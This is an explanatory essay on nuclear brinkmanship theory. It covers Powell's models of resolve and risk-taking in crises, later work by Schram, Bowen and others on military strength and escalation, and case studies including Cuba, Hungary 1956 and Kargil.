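A state's reputation for toughness is what other states believe about its resolve. Powell's equations use one quantity for a state's actual resolve and another for how resolute its adversary expects it to be. An irresolute state may get its way if its reputation leads its opponent to give in early. A resolute state that its opponent underestimates may have to run a considerable risk before the opponent realizes its mistake.

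### Reluctant leaders

Richard Betts and Marc Trachtenberg, two scholars of nuclear crises, took brinkmanship to imply that leaders are eager for risk. Powell quotes Betts's description of the strategy as a "risk-maximizing approach" and reports Trachtenberg's view that statesmen using it should want to run risks to outbid the other side. Leaders in actual crises have usually been very reluctant to do so, which would seem to count against the theory.

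Powell replied that the objection confuses accepting a risk with wanting one. No state in his model is eager to raise the risk. Each faces a series of terrible choices and may hold on a little longer at each one because giving in looks worse. For example, if the state with a resolve of 10 percent could win by running a 5 percent risk, its expected payoff would be 2.5, which is better than the −5 it gets by submitting but much worse than the 10 it would get by winning safely. It would welcome any way of getting the same concession with less danger.

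Powell also pointed out that Trachtenberg's own findings on the Cuban missile crisis fit this account. Trachtenberg concluded that leading officials thought nuclear war could begin without either side coldly deciding to start it, that they were willing to accept some risk of it, and that the risk was consciously manipulated to affect Soviet options.

The reply answers the objection by showing that reluctance is compatible with brinkmanship. But reluctance isn't evidence for brinkmanship either, because leaders who were merely trying to avoid a war would be just as reluctant. Trachtenberg's finding that officials deliberately used the risk to put pressure on the Soviet Union does support the theory. Evidence that leaders paid no attention to whether the danger would make the other side yield would count against it.

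### Whether anyone can know resolve beforehand

Resolve explains little if the only evidence for it is that a state won. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer wrote in his 2016 book *Resolve in International Politics* that scholars often infer resolve "tautologically from the outcomes" they want it to explain (quoted in New York Journal of Books).

Some definitions of resolve can lead readers to infer it, mistakenly, from the outcome of a crisis. *Resolve in International Politics* (2019), a summary of a talk by Kertzer published by the research company NSI, describes resolve as the ability to stand firm while others back down. Taken literally, this means that the side that backed down had less resolve. Powell avoids the problem by defining resolve by what a state would accept under stated conditions. The less resolute side can win in his models, so inferring resolve from the outcome would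 sometimes give the wrong answer even if the theory were entirely correct.

An independent estimate of resolve has to rest on evidence from before the outcome. Kertzer said that nobody can observe resolve directly and that another side's breaking point is hard to find, so analysts have to choose indicators and infer it from them. He divided the sources of resolve into features of the situation and characteristics of the actor. Ellsberg concluded in 1959 that successful blackmail is an art because payoffs and risks are subjective.

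People seem to agree on which indicators of resolve to use. Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo (2019), in *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?*, ran a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge hypothetical cases that differ in several respects at once. Ordinary citizens relied heavily on a country's capabilities, stakes, signals and past actions. They also thought democracies less resolved than autocracies, as did a group of elite decision makers. The experiment is good evidence of how people form expectations about resolve, but not of whether those expectations are accurate, because a hypothetical country has no true resolve to compare them with.

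Past behavior is an especially awkward indicator of resolve. The political scientists Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo reported that a state's reputation for resolve affects how likely it is to be involved in later disputes. A critic in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* objects that they actually measured whether the state had won or lost its previous dispute. States win and lose for many reasons besides resolve, so this measure indirectly brings back the circularity of inferring resolve from outcomes.

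Ellsberg's comparison of Cuba and Vietnam gives a mixed picture of what officials can know in advance about an opponent's resolve. Many American officials believed that North Vietnam had less at stake than the United States, as the Soviet Union had in Cuba. Ellsberg thought they were badly mistaken. He wrote after limited bombing had failed, when the mistake was easier to see, but by his account, intelligence analyses at the time already gave little reason to expect that it would decisively influence the leadership in Hanoi. Evidence of North Vietnam's resolve was therefore available beforehand, and the officials who chose the policy did not act on it.

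In Cuba, even American resolve was uncertain at the start. Kennedy's position grew stronger in the week after he announced the blockade, as Congress, the press, the public and the allies rallied behind him. Ellsberg stressed that nobody could have foreseen this with certainty. If support had collapsed, Kennedy would have had more to lose by holding out, and the Soviet Union would have had more reason to wait. Powell's formula leaves out such changes because he holds w, s and d constant throughout a crisis. He made this simplification because the game is much harder to analyze without it.

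Outsiders can sometimes tell which side has more resolve without being able to put a number on either, as when a government is fighting for its survival against a distant power with a minor interest. But in Powell's theory, a state that knows it is less resolute gives in before a crisis begins, so the disputes that become crises are mostly those in which it was hard to tell which side was more resolute.

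## Powell's models of who backs down

Powell's models show why a state that knows it is less resolute gives in before a crisis begins, and how much risk both states run when neither is sure which is more resolute. He developed them in two papers (1987 and 1988), a 1990 book and a 2003 article. In the 2003 article, he treats a crisis as an auction, which lets him calculate how much risk a state will run.

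### When both states know who is more resolute

Suppose A has a resolve of 9 percent, B has a resolve of 5 percent, and both know it. They take turns, starting with B, and at each turn a state either gives in or takes a step that might cause a catastrophe. The first step carries a risk of 2 percent, the second 4 percent, the third 6 percent, and so on.

B would refuse the 6 percent step even if it were sure that A would yield afterward. A therefore knows that if it takes the 4 percent step, B will give in on the next turn. Since 4 percent is well within A's resolve, A will take it. B can foresee this at the start, so it gives in at once, because taking the 2 percent step would expose it to danger without bringing it any closer to winning.

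If B was thinking of challenging A, it leaves things as they are. If A has made a demand, B accepts it. Powell points out in the 2003 article that for this to happen, the states only need to know whose resolve is greater, not each other's exact resolve.

The balance is usually clear in this way when the United States threatens the survival of a small nuclear state's government. Powell therefore expected even a small arsenal to strongly discourage the United States from trying to overthrow such a government, despite its great advantage in other weapons.

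### A crisis as an auction

Powell's 2003 model combines the rules of two kinds of auction, with bids in units of risk instead of money. In an all-pay auction, the losers pay as well as the winner. In a second-price auction, the price is the second-highest bid, so the winner may pay much less than it was willing to.

Each state decides how high it will let the total risk of catastrophe rise before it quits, and this limit is its bid. If A bids 6 percent and B bids 2 percent, the crisis continues until the risk reaches 2 percent. B then gives in and A wins, unless a catastrophe has already happened. Both states have run a 2 percent risk, and A never runs the other 4 percent it was prepared to accept.

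A bidder that is sure to lose and has to pay anyway should bid nothing. B gives in at the start for the same reason. A state that is unsure of its opponent's resolve faces a harder choice, because a higher bid gives the opponent more time to quit first but also raises the risk of catastrophe.

### How much risk to bid

The best bid is the point at which the expected gain from holding on slightly longer equals the expected loss. Setting the loss from submitting, s, to zero simplifies the calculation. A state then gains w by winning, loses d in a catastrophe and gets nothing if it submits. Its resolve R is w/(w + d), so the ratio w/d, called x here, equals R/(1 − R). A state with a resolve of 10 percent has an x of 1/9.

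Suppose the opponent is still holding on when the risk has reached r. Let h be the hazard rate at which the opponent quits as the risk rises, that is, its chance of quitting per unit of added risk. If the state accepts a small extra risk δ, there is a chance hδ that the opponent will quit during that time. The state then wins w, provided that no catastrophe has occurred, which has probability 1 − r. The expected gain is w(1 − r)hδ. The expected cost is dδ, because the extra risk brings a catastrophe that much closer. The two are equal when

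x(1 − r)h = 1.

The value of h depends on what the state believes about its opponent. Powell assumed that the probability of an opponent's resolve being R or less is

G(R) = 1 − exp(−√x/t).

The number t measures the opponent's reputation for toughness. A larger t means that high resolve is more likely. When t is about 0.48, the opponent's resolve is equally likely to be above or below 10 percent.

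Suppose both states have the same reputation and follow the same rule r(x), which gives a higher bid to a state with a higher x. Under Powell's distribution, the hazard rate of passing the opponent's value of x as x increases is 1/(2t√x). Dividing by r′(x), the rate at which the bid rises with x, converts this into a hazard rate per unit of risk:

h = 1/[2t√x · r′(x)].

Putting this into the condition for the best bid gives

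r′(x)/(1 − r) = √x/(2t).

A state with nothing to gain bids nothing, so r is 0 when x is 0. Integrating from there gives −ln(1 − r) = x^1.5/(3t), and therefore

r = 1 − exp[−x^1.5/(3t)].

Neither state can gain by departing from this rule. If a state with ratio x copied the bid of a less resolute state with a lower ratio, y, the gain from holding on a little longer would be x/y times the loss. The state would therefore do better to continue until it reached the bid the rule sets for it.

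The table applies the formula with t at about 0.48. The last column averages over the opponent's possible bids.

| Resolve | Bid | Chance that the opponent bids less | Average risk run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.8% | 38% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 50% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 8.3% | 65% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 12.5% |

A state with a resolve of 10 percent bids only about 2.5 percent. Half the time its opponent holds on longer, and the state runs the full 2.5 percent risk before giving in. The other half of the time its opponent quits first, after an average risk of about 0.5 percent. The overall average is therefore about 1.5 percent, the figure Powell reports.

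The bid is so far below 10 percent because running more risk improves the chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. A state with a resolve of 10 percent has nine times as much to lose in a catastrophe as it has to gain by winning, so each extra percentage point of risk is worth running only if it brings roughly a 9 percent chance that the opponent will yield. By the time the risk reaches 2.5 percent, the less resolute opponents have quit, and those that remain yield too slowly to make further risk worthwhile.

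Very resolute states, by contrast, bid more than the risk they would have accepted at the outset in exchange for certain victory. According to the formula, a state with a resolve of 60 percent bids about 72 percent. It does so because, as in Schelling's chess game with a die, a player who has survived several rolls has to weigh only the danger of the next one. Such high bids rarely come into play, because the opponent has usually quit long before.

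### How the less resolute state can win

If both states have the same reputation, they follow the same bidding rule in the 2003 model, and the more resolute one wins unless a catastrophe comes first. This changes when their reputations differ. If t₁ is a state's own reputation and t₂ is its opponent's, the state's bid in Powell's solution becomes

r₁ = 1 − exp[−t₁x^1.5/(3t₂²)].

A state bids more when it has a tougher reputation, because it expects its opponent to give up sooner, and bids less when its opponent has a tougher reputation.

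Suppose A's resolve is 15 percent, but B thinks it equally likely to be above or below 5 percent. B's resolve is 10 percent, and A thinks it equally likely to be above or below 10 percent. A bids about 3.5 percent and B about 5.3 percent. A gives in first because of what each state believes about the other, even though A would accept a greater risk than B for a certain victory.

In Powell's 1987 model, the less resolute state can also win. In his 1988 paper, he found that greater resolve can make a state less likely to prevail, and that reducing misperception can make a crisis less stable. He called it misleading to describe brinkmanship as a contest of resolve.

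Powell (1990) developed this line of work in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory*, which Schelling praised as the first book he had seen that successfully applied game theory to the most elusive parts of the subject. In the book's basic model with uncertainty, each state is one of two types and has to infer its opponent's type from the opponent's actions. A state may therefore escalate to appear more resolute than it is.

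A smaller example shows how such bluffing can produce all three results. A challenger demands an island from a defender. Only the challenger knows whether it is resolute or irresolute, and the defender thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it is resolute. The defender would lose 10 by giving up the island and 100 in a catastrophe, so its own resolve is 10 percent.

The defender can give in or resist, and resisting creates a 5 percent risk of catastrophe. If no catastrophe occurs, an irresolute challenger withdraws. A resolute one takes another step, which carries a 20 percent risk, and the defender then gives in. An irresolute challenger would gain 5 from the island and lose 100 in a catastrophe, so its resolve is about 5 percent.

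In this dispute's equilibrium, resolute challengers always make the demand, irresolute ones make it about 48 percent of the time, and the defender resists half of all demands. A bluffing challenger with a resolve of 5 percent therefore beats a defender with a resolve of 10 percent half the time. If irresolute challengers never made demands, the defender would take any demand as proof of resolve and give in, so every irresolute challenger would want to make one. If they all made demands, the defender would resist and they would regret it.

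Suppose the island is worth 15 to an irresolute challenger instead of 5, and the defender knows it. The challenger's resolve rises to about 13 percent, still too low for the 20 percent step. If the defender still resisted only half the time, every irresolute challenger would gain by bluffing. In the new equilibrium, the defender resists 75 percent of demands, and irresolute challengers bluff as often as before. Their bluffs succeed only a quarter of the time, even though the challenger is now more resolute than the defender.

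Better information can also be dangerous here. Suppose the challenger is irresolute, but the defender thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it is resolute, and the challenger knows the defender's estimate. The defender always gives in, and neither side runs any risk. If better intelligence lowers the estimate to 10 percent, which is closer to the truth, the defender starts to resist. The two sides then run the 5 percent risk in about a quarter of disputes with irresolute challengers.

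The 2003 model has no similar penalty for greater resolve. Each state's resolve can take any value, its bid rises smoothly with its resolve, and a reputation for toughness always helps. The island example differs because the defender knows how much the island is worth to a bluffer and therefore resists more often. A single challenger whose stake grew in secret would lose nothing, because the defender would not react.

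Kenkel and Schram (2024), in *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War*, show that this protection for private resolve holds in every game in which a state has private information about how bad war would be for it, and in which the means of raising the risk reduce every type's payoff by the same amount. In any equilibrium, types that find war less terrible face at least as high a total probability of war as the others and do at least as well. They do at least as well because a more resolute type could always copy a less resolute one, getting the same settlements with the same probabilities and suffering less if war came.

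Kenkel and Schram add that the same pattern appears in every model in Powell's 1990 book where escalation is a matter of chance. They define resolve only by a state's payoff from war, which is narrower than Powell's definition, but their theorem helps to explain his 1988 findings. Greater resolve can hurt a state when we compare two crises in which the opponent has different expectations and behaves differently. Within a single crisis, with the opponent's strategy fixed, a state does not lose by privately caring more.

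In the 1988 paper, Powell also found that giving a potential challenger a larger stake in the status quo may not make a challenge less likely, and that crises over severe conflicts of interest are less likely than crises over milder ones. Both findings contradict the simple expectation that states challenge each other more when they have more to gain and less to lose. A challenger also has to consider how its opponent will interpret a challenge and how hard it will resist.

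### Why uncertainty makes crises dangerous

In the auction model, the danger is greatest when it is hard to tell which state is more resolute. In the earlier example, a state has a resolve of 10 percent, and its opponent thinks the state's resolve is equally likely to be above or below that figure. The risk the state runs depends on the opponent's reputation.

| What the state believes about its opponent's resolve | Average risk run |
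|---|---|
| 90% chance that it is below 10% | 0.4% |
| Equally likely to be above or below 5% | 1.8% |
| Equally likely to be above or below 10% | 1.5% |
| 90% chance that it is above 10% | Less than 0.1% |

A state's opponent will usually quit early if it is probably weak, while the state itself quits early if the opponent is probably strong. When the opponent's strength is harder to guess, each state has good reason to hope that the other will give way first, so both stay in longer.

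Deterrence between rational states can therefore fail without any mistake in reasoning. Each state may correctly judge that it has a good chance of winning, enter the crisis, and learn only as the risk rises that its opponent is more resolute than expected. Powell warned that the relatively stable years after the Cuban missile crisis were a poor guide to how the United States and a new nuclear state would behave. The same model applies to both cases, but its predictions depend on how clear the balance of resolve is.

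### Faster danger and the neutrality of escalation

States in the auction model choose how much risk to run, but in a real crisis they choose how long to hold on. The two choices are equivalent if everyone knows how the risk grows with time. For example, a state that bids a 2.5 percent risk of catastrophe holds on for about two and a half days if the risk is 1 percent each day, or about two and a half hours if it is 1 percent each hour.

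Nalebuff (1986), in *Brinkmanship and Nuclear Deterrence*, showed that the risk states run in equilibrium does not depend on how quickly a crisis becomes dangerous, because they quit sooner when the danger grows faster. He called this the neutrality of escalation.

The result also holds when the rate of risk falls. Suppose safety measures halve the rate at which false alarms might lead to war during a confrontation between two rivals. If the rivals care only about the total risk, they will hold out about twice as long, and a crisis will end in war as often as before.

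This conclusion depends on the assumption that states can measure the danger and stop when they choose. Suppose a state bids 2.5 percent and believes the daily risk is 1 percent, but the true figure is 4 percent. By the time it quits, it has run a risk of nearly 10 percent. In that case, a measure that reduced the true daily risk without changing what the state believed would make the crisis safer. Neutrality also fails if the danger comes in large steps. A state that wants to run a 2.5 percent risk can't do so if the smallest available step carries a 5 percent risk.

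### Missile defense

Powell used the auction model to ask what would happen if the United States built a national missile defense. President George W. Bush had ordered the deployment of such a system in December 2002. Supporters argued that it would keep small nuclear states from deterring American intervention abroad by threatening to attack American cities.

In Powell's model, the United States first decides whether to intervene against a regional nuclear state. If it does, that state decides whether to resist, and the two bid against each other only if neither has backed down. An American missile defense reduces the expected damage from an attack by a fraction e, which raises American effective resolve, but it does not stop the other side from launching missiles.

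A more effective defense makes the United States more likely to intervene and willing to run more risk once it has. It also makes the adversary less likely to resist. But Powell found that all these effects are small unless the defense is very good.

The danger arises when the defense is good enough to encourage the United States but not good enough to discourage its opponent. Powell considered an adversary that clearly has more resolve than the United States. Without a defense, the United States quits early and the risk is low. As the defense improves and e rises, the United States' effective resolve approaches the adversary's, the balance becomes harder to judge, and the probability of a nuclear attack increases. That probability starts to fall only when the defense is so good that the United States is clearly the more resolute side.

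The simpler auction, in which both states go straight to bidding, shows how large the effect can be. The table uses the beliefs Powell chose for his missile-defense calculations. Without a defense, the United States' resolve is equally likely to be above or below 10 percent, and the adversary's resolve has a 90 percent chance of being above 10 percent. The chance of a strike on the United States is the chance of an attack multiplied by 1 − e.

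| Effectiveness of the defense | Chance of a nuclear attack | Chance that the United States is struck |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| 80% | 9.7% | 1.9% |
| 95% | 27% | 1.3% |

With these numbers, the defense has to be about 97 percent effective before a strike becomes less likely than with no defense. Powell's fuller model, in which states can back down before bidding, has the same pattern. He cited a design requirement of 95 percent effectiveness against a small attack. William Perry, a former secretary of defense, expected 80 to 90 percent effectiveness on the test range within a few years, and much less in operation.

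Everyone in the model knows exactly how good the defense is, so overconfidence does not explain the added risk. The United States accepts a greater chance of being struck because it also gets its way more often, and its expected payoff rises. A government might still think this trade worthwhile, but it could not truthfully say that the defense makes a nuclear strike on its cities less likely.

How far this applies depends heavily on the adversary's resolve. Under Powell's formula for beliefs, an opponent with a 90 percent chance of a resolve above 10 percent has a median resolve of about 83 percent. Such a government would accept a very high chance of nuclear retaliation to win, which is easier to imagine when its survival is at stake than in a border dispute. If the adversary's median resolve is 31 percent, a half-effective defense still raises the chance of an attack in the simple auction,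 from about 4 percent to about 8 percent, but it slightly reduces the chance that the United States is struck. The claim that an imperfect defense encourages risk-taking is therefore more robust than the claim that it makes a strike more likely.

### The assumptions that matter most

The prediction that the less resolute state yields at once depends on the danger growing from step to step. In the example of A and B, suppose that every step carried a 2 percent risk. B could then always tolerate one more step. If both states expected B to hold on forever, A would give in at the start, despite its greater resolve. B giving in at the start would also be an equilibrium, so the balance of resolve would no longer determine who wins.

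The auction has a similar problem, because it has more than one equilibrium. In the one Powell's appendix describes, each side's bid rises with its resolve. But if one state never quits, the other's best reply is to bid nothing, whatever its resolve, and the first state then loses nothing by refusing to quit. A shared expectation that a particular state always gives way, perhaps because it has done so in the past, could therefore sustain itself. Powell's equilibrium is reasonable to study because it gives resolve a role, but it does not follow from the auction's rules alone.

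Powell chose his distribution of resolve because it gives a formula for the bids, which most distributions do not. If x instead follows an exponential distribution, with the same even chance that resolve is above or below 10 percent, a state with a resolve of 10 percent bids about 3.8 percent rather than 2.5 and runs an average risk of about 2.4 percent rather than 1.5. States still usually stop far short of their resolve, but the 1.5 percent figure depends on Powell's choice of distribution.

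The stranger results of the early models come from equilibria in which states choose at random between options they consider equally good. The defender in the island example resists exactly half the time only because that rate makes an irresolute challenger indifferent between bluffing and staying out. Governments are unlikely to calculate their behavior so precisely, so the example is better evidence that greater resolve can backfire than that it often does.

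Finally, states in the auction can decide only when to quit, not how quickly the danger grows. Powell acknowledged that this was an important omission. A state that is winning the conventional fighting would want to lower the risk of nuclear war, since it expects to win anyway, while a losing state might want to raise it. He left that problem for later work and returned to the relation between military power and risk in 2015.

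## Military strength and the risk of escalation

In Powell's auction model, two states with the same resolve and reputation would run the same risk even if one had a large army and the other had almost none, because the model includes no fighting. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, acknowledged that accounts of brinkmanship leave out the military balance largely by assumption, and that this fits badly with the choice leaders faced in some crises, when sending more troops made both a local victory and a nuclear war more likely. Powell built this trade-off between power and risk into a new model.

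### How much force to send

The challenger moves first and chooses how much force to bring. More force gives it a better chance of winning if the conflict stays conventional. The defender then chooses how likely the conflict is to turn nuclear, and it can raise that risk further when the challenger's operation is larger. In the online appendix to *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (2025), Schram compares the defender's choice to changing the alert level of its nuclear forces in the middle of a war, which makes the war more dangerous without changing who is winning on the ground.

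Suppose that winning is worth 1 to the challenger, losing 0 and a catastrophe −19, so that its resolve is 5 percent. The table shows the challenger's expected payoff from three sizes of force, first at one level of nuclear danger and then with every risk doubled. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Force | Chance of winning | Risk of catastrophe | Payoff | Doubled risk | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
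| Small | 25% | 0.3% | 0.19 | 0.6% | 0.13 |
| Medium | 50% | 1.25% | 0.26 | 2.5% | 0.01 |
| Large | 75% | 2.8% | 0.20 | 5.6% | −0.36 |

At the lower level of danger, the medium force is best. Compared with the small force, it raises the chance of winning by 25 points and the risk by about 1 point. The large force adds another 25 points to the chance of winning but raises the risk by about 1.6 points, which is too much for a state with this resolve.

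The challenger can choose in this way if both sides know that it is more resolute. The Saltzman Institute's *Nuclear Brinkmanship and Military Power* (2012), which summarizes a lecture Powell gave on an early version of the model, states that no brinkmanship crises occur when the balance of resolve is certain. If the balance favors the defender, the challenger limits its force so that the defender can't frighten it into withdrawing.

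For example, suppose a more resolute defender could triple the risks in the table's third column. A challenger with a 50 percent chance of winning would withdraw rather than run a risk above 2.6 percent, and the defender could raise the risk to 3.75 percent. With a small force and a 25 percent chance of winning, the challenger would withdraw at a risk above 1.3 percent, but the defender could raise it only to 0.9 percent. The challenger therefore sends the small force, and the defender gains nothing by making the conflict more dangerous. In Powell's earlier models, a challenger that knew it was less resolute left things as they were, but in this model it can still try for a gain if it keeps the operation small.

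As in the earlier models, brinkmanship crises come from uncertainty. A challenger that isn't sure which side is more resolute may bring a great deal of force, and both states may then run a high risk of losing control. The challenger brings less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolute of the two.

### The stability-instability paradox

Strategists had discussed a related idea, the stability-instability paradox, since the 1960s. *Threading the Needle* (Bowen, 2026) quotes Glenn Snyder's 1965 argument that two states which know they both have second-strike capabilities will be less inhibited about starting a conventional war, because neither expects the other to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons. In a passage quoted by Charles Costanzo, Robert Jervis later argued more generally that the more stable the military balance is at the level of all-out nuclear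 war, the less stable it becomes at lower levels of violence.

Powell's version starts from the opposite case, a nuclear balance that becomes more dangerous in the sense that each increase in force adds more risk. He found that this makes conflict less likely at high levels of violence and more likely at lower levels. The last columns of the table suggest why. When the risks double, a challenger that would have sent a medium force sends a small one instead. Snyder and Powell agree that nuclear danger discourages large conventional wars, but in Powell's account it also leads to more small ones.

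The example depends on small operations being almost safe. If even the small force carried a 2 percent risk, its payoff would be about −0.14, and the challenger would send no force. In practice, the decision depends on how safe leaders believe an operation to be. Kapur (2005), in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace*, points out that the probability of escalation depends on decision makers' perceptions, which may change over time.

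A state with weak conventional forces may therefore want a military balance that carries a greater risk of escalation. Pakistan has adopted an asymmetric escalation posture, which means dispersing nuclear weapons early in a crisis and giving lower-level commanders authority to use them. Bowen finds that this made Indian leaders more cautious about using conventional force. By Powell's reasoning, the posture should do more to prevent an invasion than a raid.

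### When a longer war is the greater danger

In Powell's model, adding force always raises the risk of escalation. Schram assumes instead that this risk builds up for as long as the fighting lasts, so a force large enough to end a war quickly can lower that risk.

Schram's defender moves first and pays for conventional forces that give it a probability p of winning a conventional war. The challenger then decides whether to make a challenge, and the defender decides whether to fight or give way. Once a war starts, neither side can call it off. The probability that it ends in a nuclear exchange is

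n/[n + α/(p(1 − p))],

where n is the hazard rate of a nuclear exchange and α sets how quickly conventional wars end. If both are 0.1, the probability is 20 percent when p is 0.5 but only about 8 percent when p is 0.9, because the second war is expected to last less than half as long.

A defender that was going to fight with a strong force therefore has a reason to strengthen it further. The chance of a nuclear exchange is also 8 percent when p is 0.1, because the defender loses quickly. A defender that was going to fight with a weak force may therefore send an even weaker one. Schram found that the risk of a nuclear exchange pushes defenders toward these two extremes, although the effect is unclear for forces that are nearly evenly matched.

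Nuclear danger also changes how strong a defender must be to deter a challenge. The defender is willing to fight only if p is at least 1 − αv/(c + nN), and the challenger holds back only if p is at least αv/(c + nN). Deterrence requires both conditions to hold. Here v is the value of the prize, c is the cost of fighting per unit of time and N is the cost of a nuclear exchange, all assumed to be the same for both sides. In the table, α is 0.1, c is 2 and N is 40.

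| Value of the prize | Strength needed if n = 0 | Strength needed if n = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 75% |
| 18 | 90% | 55% |

Nuclear danger helps a defender protect a more valuable prize, where the difficulty is discouraging the challenger, but it is a drawback when the prize is less valuable, because it makes the defender less willing to fight. Schram suggests that this is why the United States relied on nuclear risk to defend West Germany but avoided it in Vietnam. Using tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam might have required even more American troops to keep the war worth fighting.

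The model could also explain why nuclear powers have fought so few wars with each other. With the more valuable prize and no nuclear danger, both sides would be willing to fight whenever the defender's chance of winning was between 10 and 90 percent. When n is 0.05, at least one side would rather avoid war, whatever the value of p.

Schram and Powell also differ on how a defender can demonstrate its resolve. Raising the nuclear risk hurts a defender only if war breaks out, so an irresolute defender can easily copy a resolute one. In Powell's model, a defender can therefore prove its resolve only by sometimes ending up in a war. Troops cost money immediately, so in Schram's model a defender can prove its resolve by deploying more of them than an irresolute one would pay for.

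The case for overwhelming force is one of the less secure parts of Schram's theory. He explains in his appendix that it no longer holds if more force always means more risk, though his other main results do. He also assumes that only the defender can build up its forces, and acknowledges that some results would fail if the challenger could do the same.

### Budapest, Kashmir and Kargil

Schram applies his theory to the Hungarian Revolution of 1956. After revolutionaries brought Imre Nagy to power in late October, Soviet leaders first considered negotiating, then sent in 30,000 troops who surrounded Budapest and crushed the revolt in about eight days. The Eisenhower administration had talked publicly of rolling back Soviet influence in Eastern Europe, so the Soviet Union ran some risk of a confrontation. Powell's theory would predict restraint, but Schram argues that Soviet leaders may have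 used more force in order to end the crisis before it could get out of control. When Khrushchev's son later asked why the Americans had stayed out, Khrushchev replied that perhaps everything had happened too quickly for them to act.

That remark explains American inaction better than it explains the size of the Soviet force. Soviet leaders also feared that the revolt would spread, which would have been reason enough to end it quickly even if nuclear weapons had not existed.

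Schram's second case has the same weakness. In 2019, India revoked the special autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir, a territory that Pakistan also claims. It sent in 40,000 to 45,000 more soldiers and police, bringing the total to about 100,000. It also shut down mobile and internet service and imposed long curfews. Pakistan's prime minister, Imran Khan, asked critics in parliament whether they wanted him to go to war. The deployment left Pakistan with few options, but it also suppressed protest by Kashmiris, and Schram had no record of the Indian government's private deliberations to show which purpose mattered more. Neither Hungary nor Kashmir in 2019 became a war between nuclear powers, so these cases can't show whether a shorter war would have been safer.

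India and Pakistan fought at Kargil in 1999, a year after both tested nuclear weapons. Early that year, Pakistani troops secretly occupied empty mountain posts on the Indian side of the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. By May they were 8 to 12 kilometers past the line and overlooked the highway that supplied Indian troops in the region. Kapur and Sumit Ganguly debated whether conflicts like this one happened because of the nuclear tests or in spite of them (Trager 2024, *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*). Costanzo quotes Kapur's view that Pakistanis expected to deter India more effectively once their nuclear status was open.

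India responded with restraint, as Powell's theory predicts. Its leaders at first used only infantry, because the foreign minister worried that air strikes would escalate the conflict. They approved air strikes on May 25 but forbade aircraft to cross the Line of Control. Indian troops then retook the heights one at a time, capturing Tiger Hill on July 4. Pakistan announced its withdrawal the same day.

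Schram's model also allows for restraint, but mainly by a defender too weak to win quickly. India was stronger, and it probably prolonged the fighting by keeping its forces on its own side of the line. Its leaders seem to have feared a wider war more than a longer one. Schram suggests that future models should let risk depend on both a conflict's scope and its duration. Bell and Macdonald (2019), in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, go further and argue that no single model is correct for every nuclear crisis.

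### Winning without escalating

Bowen argues that a nuclear power can use the threat of a limited conventional victory to make another nuclear power give way under two conditions. The challenger must be able to win while keeping to limits on where it fights, what it attacks, how many forces it uses and how long the operation takes. It must also have a strong second-strike capability, which makes it hard for the target to answer its defeat with a believable nuclear threat. The target then has to choose between conceding and starting a wider, more dangerous conflict.

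Bowen identified thirteen coercive demands backed at least partly by such threats, from the Berlin crisis of 1958 to the war in Ukraine. Only five succeeded, all of them when both conditions held. One was India's demand that Pakistan withdraw at Kargil. Another was the American demand for the removal of Soviet missiles from Cuba. The Soviet demands over Berlin failed because, in his view, the Soviet Union could defeat the Western garrison but lacked a strong second-strike capability. (How much nuclear superiority helps in a crisis is a separate dispute.)

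Bowen compares Kargil with Operation Parakram to isolate the first condition. In Parakram, India mobilized more than 500,000 troops after militants attacked its parliament in December 2001. The nuclear balance had hardly changed since 1999, but India no longer had a suitable limited option. It lacked helicopters for raids on militant camps, and it would have needed at least four to six weeks to take even small areas of Pakistan. Pakistan banned two militant groups and promised to stop infiltration into Kashmir, but it only partly followed through and did not hand over the twenty suspects India wanted.

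The comparison is complicated because India also demanded more the second time. At Kargil it wanted Pakistani troops to return to their earlier positions, while in 2002 it wanted Pakistan to end a long-standing policy and extradite people from its own territory. Ellsberg argued that a threat is more likely to work when the victim has less to lose by complying, so the larger demands could explain some of the failure. Bowen also had to judge whether each state had an effective limited option. He describes the planned American attack on Cuba as only "somewhat limited", and even Kennedy doubted that it would stay limited.

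A limited victory can be useful even if it doesn't increase anyone's fear of escalation. Kenkel and Schram distinguish "contests of nerves", in which states compete by running risks, from "contests of capabilities", in which their actions also achieve something directly. Western arms shipments to Ukraine carry some risk of a wider war, but they work mainly by helping Ukraine fight.

In a contest of capabilities, the more resolute side may run less risk. In Kenkel and Schram's example, a defender can choose a mild response with a 5 percent risk of war or a strong response with a 20 percent risk. If war is avoided, the mild response secures 40 percent of the prize and the strong one secures 75 percent. On a scale where the whole prize is worth 1, a resolute defender would lose 0.1 in a war and an irresolute one 0.3. The mild response itself reduces the resolute defender's payoff by 0.1 and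 the irresolute defender's by 0.45, while the strong response reduces them by 0.4 and 0.5. The resolute defender's expected payoff is about 0.28 from the mild response and 0.18 from the strong one, so it chooses the mild one. The irresolute defender's is about −0.09 from the mild response and 0.04 from the strong one, so it chooses the strong one and runs four times the risk of war. In this example, the riskier response is therefore a sign of less resolve.

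## Where the uncontrolled risk comes from

Powell and Schram both represent the risk of escalation as a number in their models and don't specify what produces it. In Schelling's chess game, a die produced the risk. In a 1985 article that Pauly and McDermott quote, Powell doubted that a nuclear crisis contains anything similar. He argued that even a threat that leaves something to chance relies on a particular irrational act, and that if the act is implausible, "there is nothing to be left to chance". Researchers have looked for the source of the risk in accidents, subordinates who act on their own, attacks that unintentionally threaten nuclear forces, and leaders who lose control of themselves.

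### Accidents and false alarms

The political scientist Scott Sagan studied accidents involving nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Several of the incidents that Pauly and McDermott take from him happened during the Cuban missile crisis. The United States hurriedly set up south-facing early-warning radars, which were prone to false warnings of missile attack. An American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters that took off to meet it carried nuclear-tipped missiles because standard alert procedures called for them. Such routines made the crisis more dangerous than leaders intended. Theorists of "normal accidents" expect this, because they argue that failures are bound to happen eventually in organizations whose parts are complex and tightly connected.

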